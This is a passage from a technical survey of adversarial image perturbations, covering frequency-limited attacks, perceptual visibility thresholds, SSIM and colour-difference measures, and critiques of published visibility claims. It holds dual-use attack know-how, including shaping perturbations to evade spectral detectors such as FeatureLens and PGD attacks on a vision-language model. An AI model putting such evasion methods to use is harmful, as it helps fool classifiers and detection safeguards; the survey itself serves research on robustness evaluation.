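Sharma and colleagues could see the low-frequency perturbations in their example pictures at 16/255 when the mask kept 128 or fewer frequencies in each direction. They describe the unrestricted perturbations as imperceptible, even at 32/255. They ran no viewing study to support either judgement. The claim of imperceptibility is doubtful, because the median participant in the experiment by Sen and colleagues noticed FGSM noise on the panda at 4/255. The claim that the low-frequency perturbations are visible needs less support, since one visible perturbation within the budget is enough to refute the claim that all perturbations within it are invisible.

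This shows that a budget of 16/255 does not guarantee invisibility. It does not refute the small-ball defence of norms, because the budget could be reduced to suit the frequency band where perturbations are most visible.

Maiya and colleagues report that people cannot see low-frequency perturbations on larger datasets at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, which seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues. A fourfold difference in budget probably explains most of the disagreement. Both groups relied on example pictures, so neither result establishes the budget at which these perturbations become visible.

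The 16/255 result is a weaker objection to the norm budget if the budget is only meant to keep the image's correct label unchanged. Sharma and colleagues note that a photograph of a standing woman still shows a standing woman after the low-frequency attack.

If low-frequency changes are visible, a network that relies only on low frequencies might resist invisible perturbations without the extra compute of adversarial training.

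An earlier result counts against this. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) ran an attack that searches for the smallest successful change on ImageNet photographs, then repeated it using only the lowest eighth of frequencies in each direction. Both versions succeeded every time. The mean squared change rose from 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.94 × 10⁻⁵, or from 1.3 to 2.1 brightness steps in root-mean-square terms. Guo and colleagues describe the low-frequency changes as imperceptible too, again judging from pictures. If they are right, a network that relies on low frequencies would still be open to invisible attacks.

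### Where adversarial energy lies

Papers disagree about whether adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency, partly because they measure different things. Some measure how the energy of a finished perturbation is spread across frequencies. Others confine an attack to one band and record how often it succeeds, and still others measure how strongly the network's output responds to each frequency. A network can be easy to fool at low frequencies even if an unrestricted attack puts most of its energy elsewhere.

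Guo and colleagues compared noise in different frequency ranges at exactly equal L2 norms, which their orthonormal discrete cosine transform preserves. They added random noise of a fixed norm to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, varying how many of the lowest frequencies it covered. A ResNet-50 made the most errors when the noise covered about the lowest eighth of frequencies in each direction, and the fewest when it covered all of them.

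This can be true even though the best low-frequency attack in their other experiment needed 2.5 times as much energy as the best unrestricted one. The full space contains the most efficient perturbation, but it also contains many directions that hardly affect the network, and most of the energy of random noise goes into those. An attacker who cannot see the gradient and has to try random directions therefore benefits from restricting the search to low frequencies. The restriction cut the number of queries in two such attacks by factors of about two and four.

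Maiya and colleagues attribute the opposite view, that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency, to the reasoning that changes people cannot see must be fine detail. Experiments with early defences that blurred or compressed images seemed to confirm this view, but most used CIFAR-10.

The frequencies that most affected a network's output under attack depended on the dataset. For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks they were high, and adversarial training shifted them lower. For ordinary ImageNet networks they were already low to middle, and adversarial training only concentrated them further. Attacks confined to a single frequency followed a similar pattern. High frequencies worked best against ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and low ones against adversarially trained ones, while adversarial training caused no such reversal on ImageNet.

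The frequencies a network needs for ordinary classification differ between datasets in the same way. When Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images with 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies removed, accuracy dropped by about 2% on CIFAR-10 and about 35% on ImageNet.

Sharma and colleagues attribute their CIFAR-10 result to image size, arguing that a 32-pixel image has too narrow a range of frequencies. Maiya and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs, retrained on them, and found the same pattern as at full size. This is evidence that size is not the whole explanation, although the two groups measured different things.

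A second disagreement is about whether training on low-frequency perturbations makes networks robust to them. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin and colleagues (2019) studied how networks respond to noise at different frequencies. By Maiya and colleagues' account, they claimed that such training did not work. Maiya and colleagues found that it did, on every dataset they tried. However, they used adversarial perturbations and Yin and colleagues did not, so the earlier finding may hold for noise even if it is not a general rule.

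The choice of band also affects how much accuracy a network loses in becoming more robust. When Maiya and colleagues gave low frequencies more weight in adversarial training on ImageNet, networks became more robust but less accurate on unaltered photographs. With 90% of the weight on low frequencies, robustness also fell sharply, probably because the training then put too little weight on the middle frequencies, which attacks on ImageNet also use.

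### Testing the wavelet-packet result

*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, which also proposed the NDV index, makes a more specific claim. It uses a wavelet packet transform, which splits a signal into a low half, a, and a high half, d, and then splits both halves again. After three rounds there are eight bands with three-letter names. For each band, the paper computes the cosine similarity between the original's coefficients f and the attacked image's coefficients f′:

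cos θ = |f · f′| / (‖f‖₂ ‖f′‖₂).

The average similarity over three datasets, several networks and two attacks was lowest in the daa band, at 0.647. The paper infers that perturbations concentrate there and calls this pattern counterintuitive.

The inference fails because the similarity also depends on the image. Let S² be the image's energy in a band and N² the perturbation's. If the two are uncorrelated, then f · f′ = S² and ‖f′‖₂² = S² + N², which gives

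cos θ = 1/√(1 + N²/S²).

Suppose an image has an energy of 1,000 in one band and 1 in another, and white noise adds an energy of 1 to each. The similarity is 0.9995 in the first band and 0.707 in the second. The noise is equally strong in both, but by this measure it appears concentrated in the second. Natural photographs have much less energy at high frequencies than at low ones, so white noise would always appear concentrated at high frequencies.

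Checking whether this explains the published results requires knowing which bands are perturbed, and the paper describes them inconsistently. In the body, da comes from splitting the low half, so the perturbations are in the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands, but the conclusion places them in the low-frequency parts of high-frequency bands.

The published averages support the version in the paper's conclusion over the one in its body. Solving the formula for the energy ratio gives N²/S² = 1/cos²θ − 1, which is 0.63 for band d. When a band splits, its energies divide between the two parts, so its ratio must lie between theirs. If d splits into ad and dd, as stated in the body, the parts have ratios of 0.16 and 0.48, both below 0.63. If it splits into da and dd, as stated in the conclusion, the ratios are 1.19 and 0.48, and 0.63 lies between them. This is not proof, because the figures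 are averages and the perturbations may be partly correlated with the images.

The "low" part of a high band contains that band's highest frequencies, because each high-pass split reverses the order of the frequencies in the band it produces. For example, when the Haar transform described earlier is applied to the fastest possible pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), the sums of neighbouring pairs are zero and the differences are (√2, √2), so all the energy goes to d. The two differences are equal, so the next round puts all of that energy in their sum, which is da, the "low" part of d.

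Listing the eight bands from the slowest to the fastest, with the letters in the order of the splits, removes the odd pattern:

| Band | Average cosine similarity | Implied N²/S² |
|---|---|---|
| aaa | 0.9996 | 0.0008 |
| aad | 0.9713 | 0.06 |
| add | 0.9385 | 0.14 |
| ada | 0.8994 | 0.24 |
| dda | 0.8506 | 0.38 |
| ddd | 0.7702 | 0.69 |
| dad | 0.6915 | 1.09 |
| daa | 0.6473 | 1.39 |

The perturbation gets stronger relative to the image at every step up in frequency. The same would be true of white noise added to ordinary photographs and of many other perturbations, including some with most of their energy at low frequencies, because S² falls so steeply with frequency. We could tell these cases apart from a table of N² by band, but not from the similarities.

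Low similarity also does not reliably indicate the band in which an attack works best. On CIFAR-10, the paper's own attack succeeded 95.5% of the time when confined to aaa, the band with the highest similarity, and 63.7% of the time when confined to daa, the band with the lowest. The perturbations in aaa also had a smaller average L2 norm (1.79) than those in daa (2.20).

### Frequency-limited attacks in 2026

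*Same Answer, Different Representations* (February 2026) extended these tests to vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. It attacked a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on 400 multiple-choice questions with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. PGD succeeded more than 79% of the time whether it used all frequencies, only low ones or only high ones.

The paper concludes that the model is sensitive across the spectrum. The attack results support this, and they fit the earlier finding that undefended networks have weaknesses at many frequencies. But when every version of an attack succeeds this often, differences between bands are hard to detect. A smaller perturbation budget would better test which band the model is most sensitive to.

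The same paper reports that random noise confined to either low or high frequencies changed the model's answer about half the time. It presents this as evidence against the view that such models depend mainly on low frequencies. However, the procedure as described generates full-spectrum noise, removes the unwanted frequencies and multiplies the rest by ε, so a band with fewer coefficients receives less energy at the same ε. If the low band held a fifth of the coefficients, its noise would have a quarter of the high band's energy and half its L2 norm. Equal rates of changed answers would then mean that the model was more sensitive to low frequencies for a given norm.

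*Frame the adversary*, from September 2026, replaces the norm ball with a budget based on Gabor patterns, the short waves described earlier. Kouni and colleagues present this budget as closer to human perception than pixel norms, because Gabor patterns resemble the way early vision processes images. However, the weights are based on how much each pattern overlaps with the others in the set, not on human vision. This weighting prevents redundant patterns from dominating the total. The only evidence on visibility is SSIM scores for example images, with no viewing study.

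Their attack also transferred well to networks from RobustBench. On ImageNet, perturbations built on one robust network fooled others 63.4% of the time, compared with 30.9% for AutoAttack and 32.1% for a Fourier version of PGD. These budgets also match in volume, not in norm. Even without weights, an L2 ball with the same volume as the set of changes within 4/255 has a radius of only about 2.9 on a 224 by 224 colour image, while the largest L2 norm in that set is 6.09.

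Doubling all the budgets raised AutoAttack's success rate on the robust networks from 30.9% to 41.6%, but raised the new attack's only from 63.4% to 63.5%. The original budget may already have been larger than necessary for the new attack. Tests with smaller budgets would show how much of its advantage comes from the shape of the set of allowed perturbations rather than the set's size.

### Hidden from people or hidden from a filter

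IFAP, a method from Doshisha University, shapes a perturbation to match the spectrum of the image it alters. This can hide the perturbation from software that inspects frequencies, but not necessarily from people.

The two-band image from the wavelet test makes the difference clear. The image has an energy of 1,000 at low frequencies and 1 at high frequencies. Two perturbations each have a total energy of 2, and so the same L2 norm:

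| Perturbation | Low-band energy added | High-band energy added | Rise in low band | Rise in high band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 100% |
| Matched to the image | 1.998 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

These figures assume that neither perturbation is correlated with the image. A detector that looks for unusual high-frequency energy, as FeatureLens does among other checks, would have a good chance of catching the flat perturbation. It would probably miss the matched one, because photographs vary from one another by far more than 0.2%. A filter that removes the high band would eliminate half of the flat perturbation's energy but only a thousandth of the matched one's.

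A viewer might well rank the two pictures the other way. The matched perturbation has nearly all its energy at low frequencies, where Sharma and colleagues could see changes, although they could not see unrestricted noise. Matching the overall spectrum also doesn't control where in the image the changes fall, so fine detail that grass would mask may appear on plain sky.

The matched perturbation would have a cosine similarity of 0.999 in each band, so by this measure it would be almost perfectly hidden. That score is relevant to a spectral detector, but an evaluator would still need to measure how often the detector flags attacked images and how often it flags clean ones.

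## Weighting frequencies by what the eye detects

A frequency-weighted norm meant to track visibility should take its weights from measurements of human vision. To make these measurements, an experimenter shows an observer a striped pattern, lowers its contrast until the observer can only just detect it, and repeats this with wider and narrower stripes. Contrast is the difference between the light and dark parts relative to the average brightness. Sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold contrast, so an observer who can just detect stripes with a contrast of 0.005 has a sensitivity of 200.

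The contrast sensitivity function gives the eye's sensitivity to contrast at each spatial frequency. It is band-pass, meaning it peaks at middle frequencies and falls on both sides. The reference human curve used in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) peaks at about 4 to 6 cycles per degree of visual angle. A degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.

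What the eye can resolve depends on the visual angle a pattern covers, so frequency should be measured in cycles per degree rather than cycles per image. In an 8-pixel-wide DCT block, the cosine with horizontal index k completes k/2 cycles, or k/16 of a cycle per pixel. If 32 pixels fill a degree, its frequency is 32 × k/16 = 2k cycles per degree. At twice the viewing distance, 64 pixels fill a degree and the frequency is 4k. Index 1 then moves from 2 cycles per degree to 4, near the eye's peak sensitivity, while index 7 moves from 14 to 28, where the eye is far less sensitive.

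### A threshold for each coefficient

Ahumada and Peterson published a formula in 1992 for the smallest visible change to each DCT coefficient. Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, use it to limit perturbations. For indices k₁ and k₂ and a pixel w degrees wide, the frequency is

f = √(k₁² + k₂²) / (16w).

The luminance threshold T, which is the difference between the peaks and troughs of a just-visible wave, follows from

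log₁₀ T = log₁₀[T_min / (r + (1 − r) cos²θ)] + K (log₁₀ f − log₁₀ f_min)².

T is lowest at the frequency f_min, and K sets how steeply it rises on either side. The angle θ is 0° for vertical or horizontal stripes and 90° for exact diagonals. With r = 0.7, diagonal stripes need about 1.4 times as much contrast. A last step converts luminance into a coefficient for an 8-bit image:

t = 255 T / (2 c₁ c₂ (L_max − L_min)),

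where L_max and L_min are the screen's highest and lowest luminance, and c₁ and c₂ are √(1/8) for an index of 0 and 1/2 for any other.

Deng and Karam assume a viewer 60 cm from a screen with 80 pixels per inch, which gives 33 pixels per degree, and a maximum luminance of 175 candelas per square metre. At mid-grey, T_min is then 0.93, f_min is 5.4 cycles per degree and K is 2.87. For horizontal index 3 and vertical index 0, the frequency is 6.2 cycles per degree, T is 0.95 and t is 3.9. Changing the coefficient by 3.9 adds a wave that rises and falls by about 0.7 of a brightness step.

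Moving the viewer back to 120 cm changes the thresholds as follows:

| Horizontal index | Frequency at 60 cm | Threshold at 60 cm | Frequency at 120 cm | Threshold at 120 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 12.4 | 8.9 |
| 7 | 14.4 | 12.6 | 28.9 | 124 |

Suppose one attack changes index 1 by 8 and another changes index 3 by 8. The formula predicts that the viewer sees only the second change at 60 cm and only the first at 120 cm. The files and their L2 norms are the same at both distances, so a measure of visible distortion needs a stated viewing distance. The formula doesn't account for the block itself looking smaller from farther away.

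### From thresholds to one score for an image

These thresholds take no account of the photograph, so they treat sky and grass alike. Watson (1993), in *DCT quantization matrices visually optimized for individual images*, adjusts them for each block and combines the results into a single score. He designed the method to choose compression settings, but the same arithmetic works for an attack if the error e is the DCT of the perturbation. Let c be a coefficient of the original image in block b, with indices i and j. The calculation has four steps:

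1. Adjust for brightness: t′ = t (c₀₀ / c̄₀₀)^0.649, where c₀₀ is the block's average-brightness coefficient and c̄₀₀ is its mean over the image.
2. Adjust for masking: m = max(t′, |c|^0.7 · t′^0.3).
3. Divide the change by its threshold: d = e / m.
4. Pool over all blocks and frequencies: D = (Σ|d|⁴)^(1/4).

The exponents 0.7 and 4 are the usual choices. If every threshold were the same, D would be a 4-norm of the DCT coefficients. If the exponent 4 were changed to 2 and the thresholds did not depend on the image, D would be a frequency-weighted norm with weights 1/t.

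Take a block of sky that is 1.5 times as bright as the image average and has no content at index 3. Its threshold rises from 3.9 to 5.1, so a change of 8 is 1.57 thresholds. A block of grass has average brightness and an original coefficient of 60. Masking raises its threshold to 26.4, so the same change is only 0.30 thresholds. Now let an attacker make two such changes:

| Location of the two changes | L2 norm (scale of 0 to 255) | D |
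|---|---|---|
| Two sky blocks | 11.3 | 1.87 |
| One sky block, one grass block | 11.3 | 1.57 |
| Two grass blocks | 11.3 | 0.36 |

Unlike any Lp norm of the perturbation, this score depends on the photograph, which makes it asymmetric. Removing the coefficient of 60 from the grass is a change of 60/26.4, or 2.3 thresholds, but adding a coefficient of 60 to a flat block of the same brightness is a change of 15.4 thresholds. An evaluator therefore has to specify which image is the original.

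The grey picture from earlier is a harder test. In greyscale versions of its three equal-norm perturbations, the changes are 8 brightness steps. With the thresholds for 60 cm, D is 19.6 for the uniform brightening and about 31 for the coin-toss noise. D is about 22 for the letter A if its outline cuts through the middle of 100 of the 784 blocks.

The score separates the three perturbations, but the readable letter scores barely higher than the brightening. This is because the threshold for the zero-frequency coefficient treats each block as a separate patch that an observer might see against its surroundings. When every block brightens together, there are no edges between blocks to see, yet the model still adds up 784 visible patches. Blocks entirely inside or outside the letter change by the same amount as in the brightening, so only the blocks on the outline raise the letter's score above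 that of the brightening.

Other researchers compute thresholds for pixels instead of DCT coefficients. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, use this formula for the smallest visible change, in brightness steps, where I is the highest brightness in a 3 by 3 pixel window:

- 17(1 − √(I/127)) + 3, if I is at most 127
- 3(I − 127)/128 + 3, if I is higher

The pixel formula sets the threshold at 20 steps on black, 3 on mid-grey and 6 on white, which conflicts with Watson's brightness adjustment in dark regions. For a block with a quarter of the average brightness, in an image that averages mid-grey, Watson's rule cuts the threshold by about 60%, while the pixel formula raises it almost fourfold. The display may explain part of the conflict. Deng and Karam's conversion treats luminance as proportional to pixel value, but on an ordinary screen a step between two dark values adds much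 less light than a step between two bright ones. An attack that hides its changes in shadows may therefore get a high distortion score under Watson's rule and a low one under the pixel formula.

Liu and colleagues then divide each pixel's perceived change by the standard deviation of its neighbourhood, which is a simple form of masking. As written, this gives an infinite value for any change on a perfectly flat patch. Watson's formula avoids this because its base threshold acts as a floor.

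The human evidence for the new measure is better than most in this area. Sixty people rated, from 0 (no difference) to 10, how much original CIFAR-10 images differed from versions made by three attacks that each change a few pixels. GreedyFool, which minimises the new measure, had the lowest average rating in all ten classes. The ratings support using brightness and texture to choose which pixels to change, but they don't test the exact formula or the comparison between a few changed pixels and noise over the whole picture.

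### JPEG tables as rough weights

The rounding tables in JPEG compression work as frequency weights. A coefficient's rounding error is at most half its table entry. Ahumada, Watson and Peterson propose choosing each entry so that this maximum error is exactly at the threshold of visibility.

The example table in the JPEG standard from CCITT (1992), an international telecommunications committee, is more lenient than that. The standard notes that halving its entries usually makes the compressed picture nearly indistinguishable from the original. With halved entries, the largest error is a quarter of the published value, which allows a comparison with the thresholds for 60 cm:

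| Indices (vertical, horizontal) | Threshold | Largest error with the halved JPEG table |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 17.3 | 4.0 |
| (0, 1) | 12.2 | 2.8 |
| (0, 3) | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| (0, 5) | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| (0, 7) | 12.6 | 15.3 |
| (7, 7) | 34.4 | 24.8 |

The two agree closely at the eye's peak and roughly at high frequencies. At the lowest frequencies, the JPEG table is over four times stricter. That would suit a viewer sitting further away, since doubling the distance lowers the threshold for index 1 to 4.2. The table is a reasonable source of rough weights when the viewing distance is unknown, but it doesn't adjust to the photograph.

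In *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients*, Sielmann (2023) attacked JPEG coefficients directly and measured efficiency as success rate relative to perceived distance, which he estimated with computed image measures. Changing the middle frequencies was often most efficient, especially against networks that use JPEG compression as a defence.

### Attacks with visual thresholds as budgets

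Deng and Karam applied the thresholds to universal perturbations, where the attacker computes one perturbation and adds it to every image. They started from a method that limits each pixel change to 10 brightness steps, and changed it to limit each DCT coefficient to twice its threshold. They couldn't use masking, because a universal perturbation has to work on photographs the attacker hasn't seen.

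The perturbations were trained on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested on another 50,000. The fooling rate is the share of images on which the network's label changes, whether or not the original label was correct. In the table, "middle" means coefficients whose two indices sum to between 4 and 10, and "high" means a sum of 11 or more.

| Network | Pixel limit of 10 steps | Middle frequencies | Middle and high | All frequencies |
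|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 84.8% | 86.4% | 90.1% | 93.5% |
| ResNet50 | 84.2% | 84.9% | 91.7% | 93.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.4% | 72.8% | 82.3% | 85.8% |
| Inception3 | 55.1% | 60.9% | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The new budget is larger than the old one. In one colour channel of an 8 by 8 block, a pixel limit of 10 steps allows an L2 norm of at most 80, while the limits on all 64 coefficients allow 188. The higher fooling rates are therefore an improvement only if the larger perturbations are no easier to see. Deng and Karam provide example pictures but no viewing study. They judge the middle-and-high version nearly imperceptible and the all-frequency version about as visible as the pixel-limited one.

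Limiting each coefficient separately doesn't keep their combined visibility low. If all 50,176 coefficients of one channel reach twice their thresholds on a plain grey picture, D is 2 × 50,176^(1/4), or about 30. Even a limit of one threshold per coefficient would allow a D of about 15.

The band results are more convincing. Perturbing only the middle frequencies fooled far more images than perturbing only the low or high frequencies. The middle band has 44 of the 64 coefficients, which gives an attack more directions to use. But its limits allow a smaller L2 norm per block than those of the high band (110 against 143), so the size of the budget doesn't explain its advantage over the high band. In the all-frequency perturbation, many of the lowest-frequency coefficients were exactly at their limits. This suggests that larger low-frequency changes would have fooled more images, as one would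 expect from the attacks by Sharma and colleagues.

In a follow-up paper, *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition*, Deng and Karam (2020) multiplied the thresholds by a factor that changes smoothly from one constant at low frequencies to another at high frequencies. They did this because exceeding the high-frequency thresholds made the attack more effective without, in their view, making it much more visible. The adjustment may be sensible, but the resulting budget depends partly on what helps the attack.

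*AdvJND* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2020) departs further from measured thresholds. It computes a visibility threshold for each pixel from brightness and texture, squares it, and rescales the results so that the largest equals the attack's ordinary budget ε. It then divides any value below ε/2 by four. With ε at 0.2, the pixel with the highest threshold can change by up to 51 brightness steps, and one with half that threshold by about 3. The thresholds therefore determine only how the perturbation is distributed across the image, while ε sets its maximum strength.

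This redistribution weakens the attack only slightly on detailed photographs. At ε = 0.2, a repeated gradient attack reduced a network's accuracy on an ImageNet subset from 97.82% to 1.3%, and the AdvJND version reduced it to 2.44%. The gap was larger on FashionMNIST (5.69% versus 16.57%), probably because its small greyscale pictures of clothing on plain backgrounds have less texture to hide changes in. The evaluation did not include a human study.

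In *Perception Improvement for Free*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) had people rate the visible distortion. They modified three attacks to follow either pixel thresholds or DCT thresholds, and tuned the strengths until each version fooled other networks about as often as the original did on average. Ten volunteers saw each attacked image beside the clean one for two seconds and rated it from 1 (very disturbing) to 5 (almost imperceptible distortion). For the single-step attack, the average rating rose from 1.79 to 2.88 with pixel thresholds and to 3.79 with DCT thresholds. For the other two attacks, DCT thresholds raised it from 2.12 to 3.80 and from 2.15 to 3.58.

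Gains of this size are good evidence that weighting by visibility helps, but not that the perturbations were invisible, since a 4 on this scale still means slight distortion. The attacks also didn't stay within the thresholds. The pixel version of the single-step attack could change values by 2.2 times their threshold. The DCT version multiplied the gradient by the thresholds and a constant, and didn't reduce changes that exceeded the limit.

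The improvement also involved a slight tradeoff between targets, which the equal averages don't show. With the strongest of the three attacks, the DCT version fooled ordinary networks less often than the original (55% against 67%) and adversarially trained ones more often (46% against 32%).

All four of these papers date from 2020. The 2026 budget from Kouni and colleagues also weights frequencies, but not by human vision.

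### The model's own sensitivity curve

Visual thresholds show where changes are hard to see, but an attacker also needs to know which changes affect the model. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues measured this for eight open vision-language models by treating them as observers in a vision experiment. They showed each model noise confined to a narrow band of frequencies, at up to 32 cycles per degree and 160 levels of contrast, and asked whether the image contained a pattern. They repeated this with 25 wordings of the question.

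For each frequency, they fitted the share of "yes" answers at contrast c with the curve

P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β).

The threshold is the contrast at which P is 50%, which is α(ln 2)^(1/β), and sensitivity is again 1 divided by the threshold.

No model matched the human curve in both shape and absolute sensitivity. The smaller Qwen2.5VL model came closest in shape, with a correlation of 0.86, but was among the furthest away in absolute sensitivity. LLaVA 1.5 was closest in absolute sensitivity, but its correlation in shape was only 0.54. Most models were less sensitive than people at low frequencies, and some were more sensitive at high ones. An attacker has the most to gain from frequencies where the model is more sensitive than people, because it responds to changes that they are unlikely to see.

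These curves are less reliable than human ones. The models' answers changed with the wording of the question, and the fitted formula assumes no false positives on blank images. The tested contrasts were about 0.005 apart, so any sensitivity above 200 is an extrapolation.

A second experiment tested whether the curves predict errors. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues added noise to ordinary photographs, one frequency band at a time, and adjusted its strength so that the root-mean-square change, and therefore the L2 norm, was the same for every band. For the two InternVL3 models they report, accuracy fell most when the noise was at the frequencies to which the model was most sensitive. The same pattern appeared when they removed a band from the photographs instead of adding noise to it.

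As in Guo and colleagues' test, random noise of equal norm did different amounts of damage depending on its frequency band. The result covers only two models from one family, and it may not hold for optimised attacks, because the noise was random, although the paper calls it adversarial.

The experiment also gave a small example of masking. At equal strength, the added noise was easier to see than the removal of a frequency band. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues attribute this to the noise being spread evenly and unrelated to the picture.

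### Limits of detection thresholds

The base thresholds come from experiments with one simple pattern at a time, usually on a plain background. Adversarial perturbations combine thousands of patterns on a photograph, so the masking and pooling formulas have to extend the thresholds to that case. Watson's masking rule, for example, works on a whole block. If half of a block is sky and half is leaves, the leaves raise the threshold for the entire block, and the rule underestimates how visible noise is on the sky half. The rule also doesn't account for what the picture shows, so it can't explain why people noticed changes around the cat's eyes sooner than scattered ones.

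A viewer who can zoom in is a more serious problem. At 60 cm, the threshold for horizontal index 7 is 12.6. Enlarging the picture 2.7 times moves that wave to the eye's most sensitive frequency, where the formula gives a threshold of 3.8. The other waves also reach that frequency, each at its own magnification. If an inspector tries every magnification, most of the allowance for fine detail disappears, and the budget approaches a single limit on all the coefficients. Frequency weights from the contrast sensitivity function therefore suit a threat model with a fixed display and distance, such as a road sign seen from a car, better than one in which a suspicious person examines a file.

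Finally, a detection threshold marks the point at which a change becomes visible, but gives little information about how bad a more visible change looks. A change that scores 20 doesn't necessarily look twice as bad as one that scores 10. The three perturbations of the grey picture, with scores of about 20, 22 and 31, are all far above the threshold, as are many attacks built with these budgets. To rank changes of that size, an evaluator needs ratings of visible damage, such as those Fezza and colleagues collected.

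## Structure, colour and displacement as measures of distortion

Ratings of visible damage are slow to collect, so researchers have designed formulas to predict them. The best known is structural similarity (SSIM), which Wang, Bovik and colleagues introduced in 2004. They assumed that human vision is adapted to extract structure from a scene, so they scored the loss of structure instead of adding up pixel errors. Pixel norms also weight equal steps in red, green and blue equally, although these steps are not equally visible. Colour-difference formulas correct this. Small movements within an image also produce large norms, a problem that Wasserstein distance avoids.

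### Structural similarity

SSIM compares two images one small window at a time. For an original window x and an altered window y, let μ be the average brightness, σ the standard deviation and σ_xy the covariance, which is positive when both windows are bright and dark in the same places. The window's score is the product of three terms:

- Brightness: (2μ_xμ_y + C₁) / (μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)
- Contrast: (2σ_xσ_y + C₂) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)
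- Structure: (σ_xy + C₂/2) / (σ_xσ_y + C₂/2)

Identical windows score 1 on every term. The constants prevent division by numbers near zero, and are usually 6.5 and 58.5 for brightness values from 0 to 255. The score for a whole image is the average over its windows.

The table shows four changes to a window of four pixels with values 100, 120, 100 and 120. Each change moves every value by 10 steps, so all four have an L2 norm of 20 and an L-infinity norm of 10.

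| Change | Result | Brightness term | Contrast × structure | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | 110, 130, 110, 130 | 0.996 | 1 | 0.996 |
| Stronger pattern | 90, 130, 90, 130 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Noise unrelated to the pattern | 110, 130, 90, 110 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Pattern erased | 110, 110, 110, 110 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

SSIM separates changes that no Lp norm can tell apart, but it is still closely related to squared error. If a change leaves the window's average brightness alone, the formula simplifies to

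1 − SSIM = (mean squared error) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂).

The loss of similarity is then the squared error divided by a measure of local contrast. This division builds in masking, because the same noise lowers the score less where contrast is high. Noise of 10 steps, unrelated to the image, gives a score of 0.37 on a flat window and 0.97 on a window with a standard deviation of 40. Dosselmann and Yang also derive functions that connect the two measures, and conclude that they are much more closely related than researchers had supposed.

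This relationship may help explain why SSIM did slightly worse than L2 at ranking attacked images in the study by Fezza and colleagues. Wang, in *Applications of Objective Image Quality Assessment Methods*, reports that a handful of computed quality measures consistently match viewers' ratings better than squared error does, but an advantage on one set of distortions may not carry over to adversarial noise. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean squared error*, review the poor performance of squared error as a visual measure but advise readers neither to abandon it nor to switch blindly to another.

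SSIM averages its score over windows, so it can underrate a visible change confined to a few of them. Brightening the plain grey picture from earlier by 8 steps gives a score of 0.998, and coin-toss noise of the same strength gives about 0.48. For the faint letter A, windows entirely inside or outside the outline score 0.998, and windows that the outline cuts in half score about 0.48. If the outline crosses a tenth of the windows, the average is still about 0.95 or higher, so SSIM rates a legible letter as far less damage than a fine grain.

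SSIM also falls sharply when an image shifts slightly. When a picture of black and white columns, each one pixel wide, shifts sideways by one pixel, the covariance becomes negative and the score drops to about −0.996, almost the lowest possible. SSIM has no colour term, so software usually applies it to a greyscale version of the image or averages it over the colour channels.

Attackers can optimise SSIM directly, because it has a gradient. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) searched for the misclassified version of each CIFAR-10 image with the smallest value of 1 − SSIM, and found one for every image they tried. The median value of 1 − SSIM was 0.00001 for an ordinary network, and 0.00028 and 0.0002 for two adversarially trained ones. For comparison, brightening a plain mid-grey picture by three grey levels gives 0.00027. A minimum SSIM of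 0.99 would therefore allow successful attacks on at least half of these images, even with the better of the two adversarially trained networks.

An SSIM budget is harder to enforce than a norm budget. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025) say in *DASH* that an attack cannot strictly clip an image to a chosen SSIM. It can shrink the whole perturbation until the score is high enough, but the result is not generally the nearest permitted image. SSIM is also an average of ratios over overlapping windows, so it lacks the simple geometry that makes norm balls convenient for certification.

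### Colour difference

*Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) shows that equal changes in colour values are not equally visible. The researchers took a small square of saturated green, with red, green and blue values of 15, 240 and 15, and added random noise of up to 15 steps to one channel. The noise was visible when added to the green channel but not when the same noise was added to the blue channel.

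They measure such differences with CIEDE2000, a formula from the International Commission on Illumination. It first converts each colour to lightness L, chroma C (how strong the colour is) and hue H. The distance between two colours is then

ΔE = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R_T (ΔC/S_C)(ΔH/S_H)].

Researchers fitted the weights S and R_T to large studies of human colour judgments. In Rony and colleagues' summary of the scale, people generally cannot see a difference below 1, see one between 1 and 2 only if they look closely, and notice one between 2 and 10 at a glance.

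Applying the formula to single steps of 15, on a standard screen, gives these distances:

| Channel raised by 15 steps | Starting from saturated green | Starting from mid-grey |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.2 | 7 |
| Green | 3.2 | 11 |
| Blue | 0.5 | 8 |

The values for green match Zhao and colleagues' demonstration. The blue step is hard to see on green mainly because S_C is about 6 for such a strong colour, so a change in chroma counts for only about a sixth of its size. On grey, S_C is close to 1 and the same step is obvious. The RGB norm is 15 in all six cases.

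*Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) uses a simpler measure, the L2 distance in CIELAB, the colour space on which CIEDE2000 is based. It also constructs the perturbation in that space, which adds little computation. But CIELAB distance lacks CIEDE2000's correction for strong colours. It gives the blue step on green a distance of 2.2 instead of 0.5, and so would rule out some changes that people probably can't see.

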